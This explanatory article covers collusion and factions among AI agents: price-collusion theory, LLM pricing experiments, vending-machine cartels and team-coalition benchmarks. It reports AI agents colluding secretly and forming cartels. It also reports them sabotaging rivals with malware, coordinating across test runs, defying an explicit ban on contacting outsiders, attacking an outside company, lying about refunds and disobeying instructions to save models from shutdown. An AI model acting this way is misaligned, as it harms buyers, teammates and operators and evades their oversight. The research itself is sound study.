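# Collusion and factions among AI agents

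## What do collusion and factions mean among AI agents?

Collusion among AI agents is coordination between two or more AI systems that benefits them at the expense of the people they work for, their teammates or third parties. A faction is a subgroup of agents whose members side with one another more than with the rest of their group. Both words come from the study of people. Economists and lawyers write about colluding firms, and historians and political scientists write about factions in parliaments and parties. The words became useful for AI once companies began running many language models at once in settings where one system's actions change what another encounters.

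In this field, an agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. It is usually a language model (a program that continues text) with access to tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software executes it and adds the result to the model's text, and the model writes the next command. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and sets its task. The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "principal" for much the same role.

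### How agents come to share an environment

One operator often assigns several agents to the same job. Hammond and colleagues say the likely reasons are that parts of the job must happen at the same time, the whole job is too complex for one agent, or the operator wants a backup in case one fails. The AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, is one such team. According to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, the project began with four agents. The researchers gave them a shared goal, memory files, a virtual computer each, a group chat, email and shared documents.

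Agents of different operators also meet as rivals, most clearly in a market where each sets prices for its own firm. Copies of one model often run in parallel with no common task, because software is easy to copy. A laboratory that tests a model may start many runs at once and expect them to be independent, but the runs can influence each other. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in August 2026 that instances of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs.

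Agents can affect each other without exchanging messages. One agent may edit a file that another later reads, or a seller's agent may cut its price and change what a rival earns. Agents can also vote. The business outlet Inc. Russia reports that the company Emergence AI built eight virtual towns with ten agents in each, and that agents could amend their town's constitution if 70% of those still alive agreed. Agents also influence each other more slowly through reputation scores and tool registries, which new agents use to learn whom to trust and what to use. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that colluding agents could shape these records so that a convention in their favour outlasts the agents that started it.

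### When cooperation becomes collusion

Agents cooperate when they act together so that each makes more progress toward its goal than it would alone. A coalition is a subset of agents that coordinate their actions for a shared benefit. Neither term implies wrongdoing.

The same agreement between AI agents can be cooperation or collusion, depending on whether it harms other people. Suppose two agents that plan parcel routes in the same town exchange a few messages and agree that one will serve the streets north of the river and the other the streets south of it. If both work for one courier company, the company saves fuel and customers get their parcels as before, which is cooperation that the operator probably hoped for. If they work for two competing companies, exactly the same messages create a cartel, because each household has only one courier left to choose from and prices go up.

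Researchers agree that collusion harms others but disagree about what else defines it. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) restricts collusion to secret coordination against the system designer's rules, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses nearly the same wording. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) starts from a common definition that does not require secrecy, in which agents coordinate to deviate from rules or norms for an advantage at the expense of others. *Colosseum* (2026) considers collusion within a team, where a coalition of at least two members steers the team towards a different objective from the one its designer wants it to maximise.

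Secrecy looks like a poor criterion for collusion. In an exploratory experiment in *Sticky Collusion* (2026), GPT-6-Luna agents judged a partner's work. Agents with a history of accepting each other's work accepted it in 50 of 60 verdicts even though the log of the work had not arrived, compared with 5 of 60 for agents whose memories had been wiped. The colluding agents then openly told an auditor that the log was missing, and none covered for its partner, but anyone who relied on their verdicts was still worse off.

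Collusion can also be tacit, which means that the agents sustain it without exchanging messages or making an agreement. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, hold that agents must communicate to collude, but they count watching another agent's past actions as communication, so the disagreement is mostly about what the word "communication" means.

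Agents can also agree through conformity, where an agent adopts a choice because others in the group have made it. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment in which a thousand agents each chose between two meaningless options. The agents began to agree even though there was no right answer and no reward for agreeing. A group can therefore look united when its members aren't pursuing a shared benefit, so conformity should be ruled out before the group is called a coalition.

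### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory has a standard explanation for why agents that would all gain from an agreement may still fail to keep it. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, judged by that player's own goal. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can raise its payoff by changing only its own choice. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which is played only once, the equilibrium gives both players lower payoffs than another pair of choices would.

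Suppose two sellers' agents must each decide, once and simultaneously, whether to keep a high price or cut it. The result also affects the buyers, who make no choice.

| | Agent B holds | Agent B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A holds | A 3, B 3, buyers 0 | A 0, B 5, buyers 1 |
| Agent A cuts | A 5, B 0, buyers 1 | A 1, B 1, buyers 4 |

If B holds its price, A earns 3 by holding and 5 by cutting. If B cuts, A earns 0 by holding and 1 by cutting. So A does better by cutting whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both cut and earn 1 each, although each would earn 3 if both held. A promise to hold the price would not help, because each agent gains by breaking it and there is no later round in which the other could retaliate. Repeated play makes retaliation possible, and most of the theory of price collusion depends on this.

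The payoffs in every cell add up to six, so the buyers lose exactly what the sellers gain. The sellers' dilemma therefore protects the buyers.

Rose and colleagues quote a formal definition by Foxabbott and colleagues (2023) that fits this table well. In it, π is the way the players act now, π′ is an alternative, and U is a player's payoff. The alternative is weakly collusive if U(π′) > U(π) for each of at least two colluders and U(π′) < U(π) for every victim. It is strongly collusive if π and π′ are also both Nash equilibria. When both sellers switch from cutting to holding, each seller's payoff rises from 1 to 3 and the buyers' payoff falls from 4 to 0, so the switch is weakly collusive. It is not strongly collusive in a single round, because either seller would then want to cut.

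Copies of one model complicate the argument. Hammond and colleagues point out that an agent facing a near-duplicate of itself might expect the other to choose as it does. Suppose A believes that B will match its choice with probability q, whichever choice A makes. Holding then has an expected payoff of 3q, and cutting has an expected payoff of q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q. Holding has the higher expected payoff when q exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers call this way of reasoning evidential decision theory. Its critics reply that A's choice does not cause B's, so A should treat B's choice as fixed, which makes cutting the better choice again. If language-model agents reason evidentially, buyers have some cause to worry about a market in which every seller uses the same model.

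### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of multi-agent systems by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how closely the agents' objectives align.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to fit their actions together. The survey includes a small experiment in which researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but greater driving skill would not remove the failure, because it came from incompatible conventions. Better communication might, and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at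 communicating.

In their vocabulary, conflict is any outcome off the Pareto frontier among agents whose objectives only partly overlap. An outcome is off the frontier if at least one agent could do better without any other doing worse. Emptying a shared fishery counts as conflict even if nobody attacks anybody.

Collusion is unwanted cooperation. Hammond and colleagues include cases where agents have no competitive pressure to overcome and already share a goal, but their operators do not share it.

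In the price game, whether cooperation is desirable depends on whose interests count. Mutual price cutting lies off the Pareto frontier for the two sellers alone, so it would pass for conflict between them, but once buyers count as well, it is how a market is meant to work. Somebody has to decide whose interests matter, because inspecting the agents can't settle which description applies.

### Uniting, splitting and taking up a new aim

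An observer can distinguish three outcomes without knowing the agents' incentives. The agents may unite against an outsider's interest, as the two rival couriers did, they may split into factions, or the group may pursue a goal that no operator set.

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how Anthropic gave agents access to one computer system and told them to rewrite the same program in different programming languages, without mentioning at first that other agents existed. *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (Machine, 2026) reports that the agents began fighting within four hours of noticing one another. Anderson adds that some sabotaged the others with self-replicating malware. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, this is conflict because the tasks were incompatible. It would be a fight between factions if each side had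 several agents.

Factions have no category of their own in that scheme, and a group can split even when every member has the same instructions. In *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) give the example of driving agents, which may interpret the same warning to slow down because of road conditions differently. They argue that aligning each agent with its instructions does not ensure that the group will agree. Their paper is a position paper, and it supports this claim with argument and other people's studies.

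Hammond and colleagues compare a group with its own aim to a termite colony. It makes little sense to say that one termite has the goal of building a mound, but that goal predicts very well what the colony will do. In early 2025 they knew of no such case among agents built on language models that posed an obvious risk. One of the Emergence AI towns may have had a group aim of this kind. All ten of its agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and according to Inc. Russia they concluded, while analysing their own economy, that they had to contact people outside the simulation. They divided up the work, opened public channels and got answers from four real people. No operator had asked for this, and the agents kept pursuing the aim through four successive rounds of restrictions, including an outright ban in their instructions. However, this is a single town in a press account, and each of the ten copies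 of the model may have had the aim separately, in which case the group added only the division of labour.

These outcomes often occur together. If ten agents vote on how to spend an operator's budget and four agree to back each other's proposals, those four are a coalition. The other six, who keep losing votes, see them as a faction, as outsiders often see a coalition. If the proposals waste the operator's money, the arrangement is also collusion. The OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 combined two of the outcomes, because they worked together against an outside company and no operator had set them that target.

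### What an observer can tell about intent

Collusion among people suggests a plan, and courts look for one. An observer of AI agents can see their actions and messages, and sometimes their written reasoning or the model's internal activity. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) cautions that it may be impossible to ascribe intent in the traditional sense to such a system. Rose and colleagues, who doubt that language models have coherent preferences, leave intent out of their definition. They judge an action by whether the platform's operator or another outside party considers it harmful.

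Rose and colleagues would like to establish that communication caused the harm, even without intent, meaning that the agent would not have acted as it did without the message. Checking this requires rerunning the episode without the message, which is rarely possible after a real incident. They therefore use a weaker test, under which a group colludes if its members have communicated and all take the harmful action. This test also counts an agent as a colluder if it would have done the same thing alone. That is a real risk with copies of one model, whose choices can match because they share an origin.

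Agents' written reasoning may not reveal collusion. In one environment that Rose and colleagues studied, agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Agents can also misjudge each other's intentions. In Anthropic's experiment, they concluded that their rivals were interfering on purpose, although their incompatible assignments would be enough to explain the first clashes.

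Controlled reruns can better identify why agents act as they do, at least in a laboratory. *Sticky Collusion* saved agents' histories and restarted the agents from different points. Colluding agents offered 7.2 points for a complete log, compared with 10.8 from agents with wiped memories. Agents restarted from a point before any collusion offered only 6.8, so the low bids came from the earlier rounds of play for a reward, not from collusion. The bids therefore don't show that colluding agents preferred not to know what the log contained.

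## Can agents collude on prices without being told to?

Sellers that meet every day, unlike those in the one-round price game, can answer a price cut with one of their own. Economists use this to explain how a cartel can last without a contract. Pricing programs, and more recently language-model agents, have reached high prices in experiments where nobody told them to collude. Showing that a threat of punishment kept the prices high is harder, because copies of one model might make the same choice without any threat.

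### How repetition sustains a high price

Suppose several sellers have the same costs and offer the same product, and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Sellers that tie for the lowest price share the customers equally. Economists call this Bertrand competition. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for three sellers with a cost of 10. In a single round, competition pushes the price down to about 10, because a rival can profitably undercut any higher price.

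Suppose all the sellers charge 15 and together sell one unit per round. The total profit is 5, so each earns 5/n. A seller that charges slightly less than 15 takes the whole market and earns almost 5 in that round. The others then start a price war, in which everyone charges 10 from then on and earns nothing.

Whether the undercut is worthwhile depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a profit in the next round counts compared with the same profit now. It can also stand for the probability that the market will still exist in the next round. A seller that keeps to the high price earns

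5/n + δ(5/n) + δ²(5/n) + … = (5/n)/(1 − δ).

The undercut earns 5 once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the high price is therefore at least as good if (5/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The 5 cancels out, so the condition is the same for any shared price above cost.

| Sellers | Profit per seller and round at a price of 15 | Lowest δ that sustains it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.50 | 1/2 |
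| 3 | 1.67 | 2/3 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 7/8 |

With δ at 0.8, three sellers can collude, because keeping the high price is worth 8.33 to each of them and undercutting is worth only 5. With eight sellers, keeping the high price is worth only 3.13 to each, so collusion fails. If δ is the probability that the market continues, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so the condition for collusion is that the market lasts, on average, at least as many rounds as it has sellers.

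Collusion is easier to sustain when rivals detect price cuts quickly. If they need two rounds to notice a cut, the undercutter takes the whole market for both rounds and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 1 − 1/n, which for two sellers means a δ of at least 0.71. Software that checks prices every few minutes detects a cut almost at once, and its rounds are so close together that δ is nearly 1. Discounting of future profits is therefore unlikely to stop such software from colluding.

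However, charging 10 in every round is also an equilibrium. Under the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any average payoff. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) points out that an agent may still lack the reasoning ability to reach a cooperative equilibrium. A known final round also undermines collusion in theory. Nobody can punish a price cut in the last round, so everyone cuts then. Since everyone will cut in the last round anyway, players have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

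### Q-learning programs and petrol stations

In the best-known early experiment, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello let pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, an older trial-and-error learning method, and nobody gave them a strategy or a way to communicate.

Each program kept a table. A row stood for the prices that the sellers had charged in the previous period, and a column for a price that the program could charge now. Each cell held a number Q, the program's estimate of its total discounted profit if it charged that price in that situation and chose well afterwards. After every period the program corrected one cell:

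new Q = (1 − λ) × old Q + λ × (profit now + δ × highest Q in the new row),

where λ sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The programs began by choosing prices largely at random. As time passed they experimented less and more often chose the price with the highest Q.

The last term in the formula lets a program learn that undercutting is costly. With the payoffs of the one-round price game (3 if both hold, 1 if both cut, 5 for cutting alone) and δ at 0.9, holding forever is worth 30, while a cut followed by an endless price war is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. If the rival tends to answer a cut with a low price, the cut leads to a row with low values, which reduce the program's estimate for cutting. Even a two-period price war makes the cut unprofitable, because it loses the program 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42, more than the 2 it gained by cutting.

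Calvano and colleagues tested whether the programs had learned to punish undercutting, since prices might also have stayed high because the programs stopped experimenting before they discovered that undercutting was profitable. Once prices had settled, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period, then let it choose freely again. The rival cut its price too, and both prices climbed back over several periods. The punishment generally made the first cut unprofitable. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, likewise describe these strategies as reward and punishment, with punishments that fade over time.

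Critics doubted that this would happen outside a simulation. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) repeats the two practical objections, that the programs need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. The programs took hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. At one price change a day, 500,000 periods would take almost 1,400 years. A firm could train its program in a simulated market first, but the program would learn to deal with a simulated rival rather than a real one.

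Another objection is that the result depends on how little the programs know. Fish and colleagues cite Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), who found that outcomes could change substantially when Q-learning programs received the information that higher prices reduce demand. Calvano and colleagues had varied the costs, the demand and the number of sellers and still found high prices. Their tests show that the result wasn't specific to one market, but they don't show whether it depends on what the programs know.

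The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu inferred from abrupt changes in pricing behaviour which stations had adopted pricing software. Margins rose at stations with local competitors but not at local monopolies. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. Better demand forecasting should help a monopolist too, so the software probably raised margins by weakening competition. But the study can't show whether the programs punished price cuts, or even which method they used.

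This work is now mainly of historical interest, because language models don't need to be trained in the particular market. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI tools for pricing.

### Language-model agents and the wording of a prompt

Fish and colleagues put agents built on GPT-4 into the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Two agents each set a price for 300 periods. The products differed slightly, so a cheaper seller attracted more customers but not all of them. Each agent knew its own cost and saw both agents' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods. It also wrote plans and insights for its next turn. The agents could not exchange messages, and nobody told them that the competitor was a program.

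The researchers used two prompts. Both made long-run profit the top priority and instructed the agent to explore different strategies. The first added that the agent should not undermine profitability. The second mentioned risky or aggressive options and included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. The researchers ran each prompt 21 times, and both led to prices above the one-round equilibrium. Prices were markedly higher with the first prompt, and the two sellers' combined profits came close to those of a single monopolist.

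An operator would have trouble foreseeing this from the prompt's wording. Asking the model does not help either, since ChatGPT replied to Fish and colleagues that it would not lead a user into collusion. The behaviour persists in newer models. In February 2026 the researchers ran the first prompt on GPT-5.2, and its average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 in the one-round equilibrium and 1.92 under a monopoly.

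To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an early period and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Across 3,024 such tests, the agent's next price rose by an average of about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The researchers also erased the agent's insights each time, which could itself have affected prices but can't explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects. Worry about price wars therefore contributes modestly to high prices.

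There is less evidence that the agents punished each other. When the competitor's price was a dollar higher, the agent's own price in the next period was about 10 cents higher with the first prompt and about 2 cents higher with the second. This link is far weaker than the price war in the theory would produce, and agents that just follow the market would show the same pattern.

The repeated-game condition predicts that impatient sellers will charge lower prices. Fish and colleagues tested this by changing the second prompt to say that the user prefers earlier profits to later ones. The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. Perhaps the instruction did not make the agents impatient enough to cross the threshold. Or perhaps they don't weigh future profits as the theory assumes and merely follow the common business advice that price wars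 are bad.

### Dividing a market

Sellers can also avoid competition by each keeping to its own part of the market, as the rival couriers did. Lin and colleagues tested this with Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and their total output sets the price. Two agents could each make two products. The price of a product was 100 − Q/2, where Q was the total quantity, and each agent could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. The agents could not communicate and did not know that the game would last 50 rounds.

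In a representative run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up as the only producer of one product. Consumer surplus, the amount by which buyers value their purchases above what they pay, fell to about 73% of its level in the one-round equilibrium. Based on the demand and cost figures, the two firms together make about 73 units of each product in that equilibrium and sell them at about 63. Two monopolists, each selling one product, would make 60 units each and charge 70. That would leave buyers with 67% of the equilibrium surplus, so the agents came close to full collusion.

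The agents never went back into a market they had left, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that the agents expected retaliation. In theory, the threat of retaliation would be a good reason to stay out. A firm with a monopoly in one product earns 1,800 a round, and entering the other market would add at most 200 before the rival responded. If both firms then returned to the equilibrium, each would earn about 1,444. Staying out is better whenever δ is at least 0.36, which is less patience than two Bertrand sellers need to collude.

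But an agent might also stay out of a market from habit, because it sees only the last 15 rounds of data and may keep repeating a plan to specialise in its notes. Lin and colleagues did not report forcing an agent back into the market it had abandoned, which would have shown whether its rival retaliates. Specialising is also partly efficient, because each firm makes one product more cheaply. Many of the six models they tested divided the markets, but only a few also restricted production enough to hurt consumers.

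### Cartels among vending machines

The agents in Fish and Lin's experiments could not talk to each other. But in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs in which each agent runs a vending machine at the same location, the agents can email each other, trade and transfer money, according to TechFeed. Each agent starts with 500 dollars, and its score is its balance after a simulated year.

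In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel with Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Claude World reports that they agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Nobody had asked for a cartel, but the agents were under strong pressure to earn money. According to *Andon Labs*, an online summary of tests by the company of that name, the prompt used for the later model Claude Mythos Preview included a threat to shut down underperforming agents.

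According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed the lying and the cartels in its own models' behaviour to two kinds of training, one specific to business and one meant to make Claude resistant to hostile agents. Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model still fixed prices and divided markets, though less often than its predecessors, and that it no longer lied about refunds. Anderson's claim that the behaviours disappeared is therefore too strong.

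Leaving out the training also meant that Opus 4.8 made less money. In a post relayed by Backlist, Andon Labs' Lukas Petersson cites Anthropic's finding that weak resistance to hostile agents was one reason. Cartels returned with the next model, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it was the only model to start price collusion in an Arena round with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Training probably affects how readily a model colludes, but we can't tell which part of the training is responsible by comparing two models that differ in many ways.

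The cartels are often fragile. In July 2026, Andon Labs ran a round with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, which come from three different companies. The agents knew that their competitors were AI systems but not which ones. All three bought drinks at $1.50, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Reece (2026). This reduced Sol's margin from 65 cents to 64 and would have tripled its sales if every customer chose the cheapest machine. TechFeed counts 11 broken agreements by one of the three models, two by another and one by the third.

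Three sellers that set prices every day for a year should easily be patient enough to keep such an agreement. The competition may explain why they didn't. If only the most profitable agents survive, a price floor that raises everyone's profits equally doesn't improve any agent's chances, but breaking the agreement can move an agent up the ranking. Sol did finish first, with about $7,400 against $7,000 for Opus 5.

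### Price games with and without messages

Vending-Bench involves suppliers, refunds and customers as well as prices. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang and colleagues studied pricing alone, using the three-seller game described earlier. The sellers set prices for ten rounds and could broadcast messages to each other. The researchers ran the game five times with each of three prompts, none of which mentioned collusion. They found collusion in one run with a basic prompt, in none when they added advice to value long-term returns, and in three when they also gave the agents a patient, reward-seeking personality.

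With only five runs per prompt, these differences could easily be chance. The measure is also looser than Huang and colleagues' own definition of tacit collusion, which is high joint profit that the agents sustain by deterring one another from deviating. They counted a run as collusive if prices rose over the ten rounds or stayed at 15 or more, without testing whether anything deterred agents from cutting prices.

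In a clearer case from the same study, two agents helped each other at a third's expense. Three agents, A, B and C, queued for a computer that was cheap for only 20 hours, but together they needed 30. An agent that had finished a stage of its job could move another agent to the front of the queue. A did this for C in four of six trials, sometimes explicitly to gain an ally, and C returned the favour in four of six. When the favour was free, A and C tended to finish both stages and leave B unable to complete its job. Charging 80 dollars per favour made the alliance short-lived.

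Anthropic ran a Bertrand game in August 2026 with three to eight agents, all with a wholesale cost of 10. In some experiments, the agents could communicate privately through a back-channel. One agent warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the group had explicitly agreed on price floors. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) examines whether agents accept a private channel when it is presented as unfair to others.

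Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Anthropic also calls this collusion, but matching prices alone don't prove it, because eight sellers competing fiercely would also charge the same price, 10 or just above it. Anthropic doesn't report the price levels or the number of runs for this version, so we can't tell how much buyers lost, if anything. The version with a back-channel is much better evidence of collusion, because the agents stated what they were agreeing to.

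### Did the agents collude or just choose alike?

Suppose a model tends to answer 12 when asked to price a product that costs the seller 10. If every seller uses that model, every seller charges 12. Buyers pay more than they would in a competitive market, but no agent is keeping its price high because of what the others might do.

Anthropic's other experiments show that its agents often make surprisingly similar choices. When 30 agents on the same model began a programming project together, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When a group had to create something impressive, more than half the agents built one of two kinds of program.

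None of these choices needed an agreement, so a matching price doesn't need one either. Anthropic suggests that competition can disappear when agents behave similarly. On a public board, agents may also conform by copying a price that most others already charge.

Agents do not always benefit from making the same choice, however. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards. In another experiment, agents flooded a shared system with requests for their jobs, and in one run it accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. Similarity between agents can explain why they choose the same price, but explaining why that price is high requires the further assumption that the model tends to choose high prices.

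Some of Fish and colleagues' results suggest such a preference. With the first prompt, some agents charged even more than a monopolist would, which reduces both sellers' profits and makes no sense for a cartel. The instruction to prefer earlier profits had almost no effect, as one would expect if the agents were not calculating whether a price war was worth the risk. However, when Fish and colleagues paired an agent using the first prompt with one using the second, both kept their prices above the competitive level, but the agent with the first prompt charged less than it did against a copy with the same prompt, so its price depended partly on how its competitor behaved.

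Market division is harder to explain by the agents' similarity. Lin and colleagues paired only identical models, and two agents that chose alike would make the same product. When their costs differ, a shared rule such as "make what is cheapest for you" is enough to lead them to different products. But GPT-4.1 agents also divided the markets when both firms had the same costs for both products. Ordinary adaptation could still explain this without fear of retaliation, if a small random difference in the first rounds led each agent to specialise in what had sold well for it.

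The vending-machine cartels are the strongest evidence of collusion that similarity between the agents can't explain. Their members came from different companies, proposed specific prices and agreed to them before changing what they charged. So agents sometimes collude without being told to, at least when they can talk to each other. For agents that can't communicate, the existing experiments are better evidence of high prices than of collusion.

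Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Fish and colleagues count any price above the competitive level as algorithmic collusion if learning algorithms produced it without human design, so a high price that arises because sellers use the same model would qualify. Buyers pay the same whether the price comes from a shared model or a cartel, but the remedies differ. Requiring sellers to use different models might lower the price in the first case, but it would not have stopped the cartel of Claude, Gemini and GPT agents. Competition law, which has traditionally looked for an agreement between firms, may also treat the two cases differently.

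Experiments could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time.

| Change to the experiment | Prediction if the agents collude | Prediction if they merely choose alike |
|---|---|---|
| Force one seller to cut its price for one round | The others cut sharply, then prices recover | The others mostly keep their usual price |
| Hide the competitors' prices | Prices fall towards the competitive level | Prices stay where they were |
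| Replace some copies with other models | High prices can survive | Prices drift apart |
| Announce the last round, or add sellers | Prices fall as the theory predicts | Prices change little |

The forced price cut is the most informative of these, but the response can be hard to interpret because a seller that competes honestly may also lower its price when a rival does, to keep its customers. A seller that was punishing its rival would cut its price by more than its own profit in that round justifies, then return to the high price. Fish and colleagues came closest to this test when they changed an agent's plans and recorded its next price, but they did not report how its competitor responded.

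## Will agents join a secret coalition against their team or their operator?

Most of the models researchers have tested accept a secret advantage when offered one, and many disobey instructions in order to save another model from shutdown. Agents that are only given a private channel talk more like conspirators, but on average they don't clearly gain from it. These results come from three 2026 studies, which differ in how much the researchers prompted the behaviour. Motwani and colleagues had already studied hidden messages between models in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024).

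### Measuring harm to a team

Sellers' goals conflict with buyers' from the start, but agents on one team are supposed to share a goal. *Colosseum* (February 2026, since revised) tests teams on tasks whose best possible result the researchers can calculate. Each task is a distributed constraint optimisation problem. Each decision belongs to one agent and has a finite list of options, and several scoring functions each depend on some of the decisions. The team's result is the sum of the scores, which every agent is supposed to maximise. No agent knows the whole problem, so the agents have to exchange messages.

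In the main test, six agents act for software engineers who divide up tickets in the style of the project tool Jira. Each agent has its own skills and free hours. The agents discuss the tickets, then each claims one or skips. The team earns points for each claimed ticket, and urgent tickets earn more. It loses points when an agent lacks the skills or time for its ticket, or when two agents claim the same ticket. In the other tests, agents schedule meetings or manage hospital departments that depend on shared supplies.

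A coalition has a second objective that the designer of the team doesn't know about. *Colosseum* models its members as if they maximised

(1 − λ) × the team's result + λ × the coalition's result,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 a member works only for the team, and at λ = 1 only for the coalition.

Overall regret measures the harm to the team as the best possible team result minus the actual one. Each agent's own regret is the most it could have earned by changing only its own choice, minus what it earned. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the outsiders minus the average regret of the members, so it is high when the members get what they want and the outsiders don't.

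Here is an invented example. Agents A, B and C must cover three tasks, for which they earn these points:

| | Code | Tests | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The team's result is the sum of the three agents' points, minus 10 if two agents claim the same task. The best division gives A the code, B the tests and C the manual, for a total of 19. Suppose B and C secretly care only about their joint points. B claims the code first, C takes the tests, and A writes the manual to avoid a clash. B and C together earn 11 instead of 9, but the team earns 16 instead of 19. Overall regret is 3, or about 16% of the best result. A's regret is 5, because A would have earned 10 instead of 5 by also claiming the code. The penalty for the clash would have reduced the team's result but not A's points. B and C have no regret, so the coalition advantage is 5. Under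 the best division it would have been −1, because B would have preferred the code.

For a given λ, the members value the honest division at 19(1 − λ) + 9λ and the secret one at 16(1 − λ) + 11λ. The secret division is worth more to them when λ is above 0.6.

Agents' behaviour reveals only a range for λ, even when the prompt specifies an exact value. If the prompt tells B and C to care only about the coalition and they still settle on the honest division, they have acted as if λ were below 0.6. They may have put the team first, or they may have lacked the skill to carry out the plan. Agents with no secret aim could also choose the 16-point division by mistake. Regret therefore can't establish collusion without a comparison, which is why *Colosseum* also ran the same tasks without a private channel. Regret also covers only the harms that the designer included in the score. If two scheduling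 agents leak someone's calendar but choose the right time for the meeting, regret stays at zero unless the score penalises leaks.

### What agents do with a private channel

*Colosseum* calls collusion unprompted when the only addition is a private channel between two randomly chosen agents. It gives every agent the same instructions as in the comparison runs and presents the private channel no differently from the public one.

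A language model then rated the agents' messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. Across 19 models, with ten pairs of runs each, the private channel raised the rating by an average of 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but its confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19. The agents' messages therefore became more collusive, but the test did not show a reliable gain for the coalition and was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

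The researchers call it "collusion on paper" when agents use their messages to plan collusion but mostly choose actions that don't carry out the plan. In one unprompted run with the model Kimi K2, an agent called Zelda told its partner on the private channel that it would publicly claim a coding ticket so that another agent would switch to testing. It later reported, "Our strategy is working perfectly." But coalitions of Kimi K2 agents gained little even when the researchers let them choose first, and they didn't take better options that were open to them.

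The increase in the rating may overstate how much the agents conspired. On the simplest of the three rating scales, a 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so two agents that sort out their tickets in private might get a 2 without plotting against the team. However, when three people rated 36 of the transcripts, the model agreed with their consensus about as well as an individual person did. The raters agreed with each other fairly well on whether collusion had occurred, but less well on whether agents had planned to manipulate others.

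The reverse pattern is hidden collusion, where the messages look innocent but the pair gains. The main example is GPT-4.1-mini. In 50 pairs of runs, the private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18, with an interval of 0.07 to 4.30. The researchers treat this result as exploratory because they chose the model after it stood out among the 19. A private channel might also help two agents just by letting them settle their plans faster than the rest of the team, and the comparison runs can't separate this from an intention to exploit the others.

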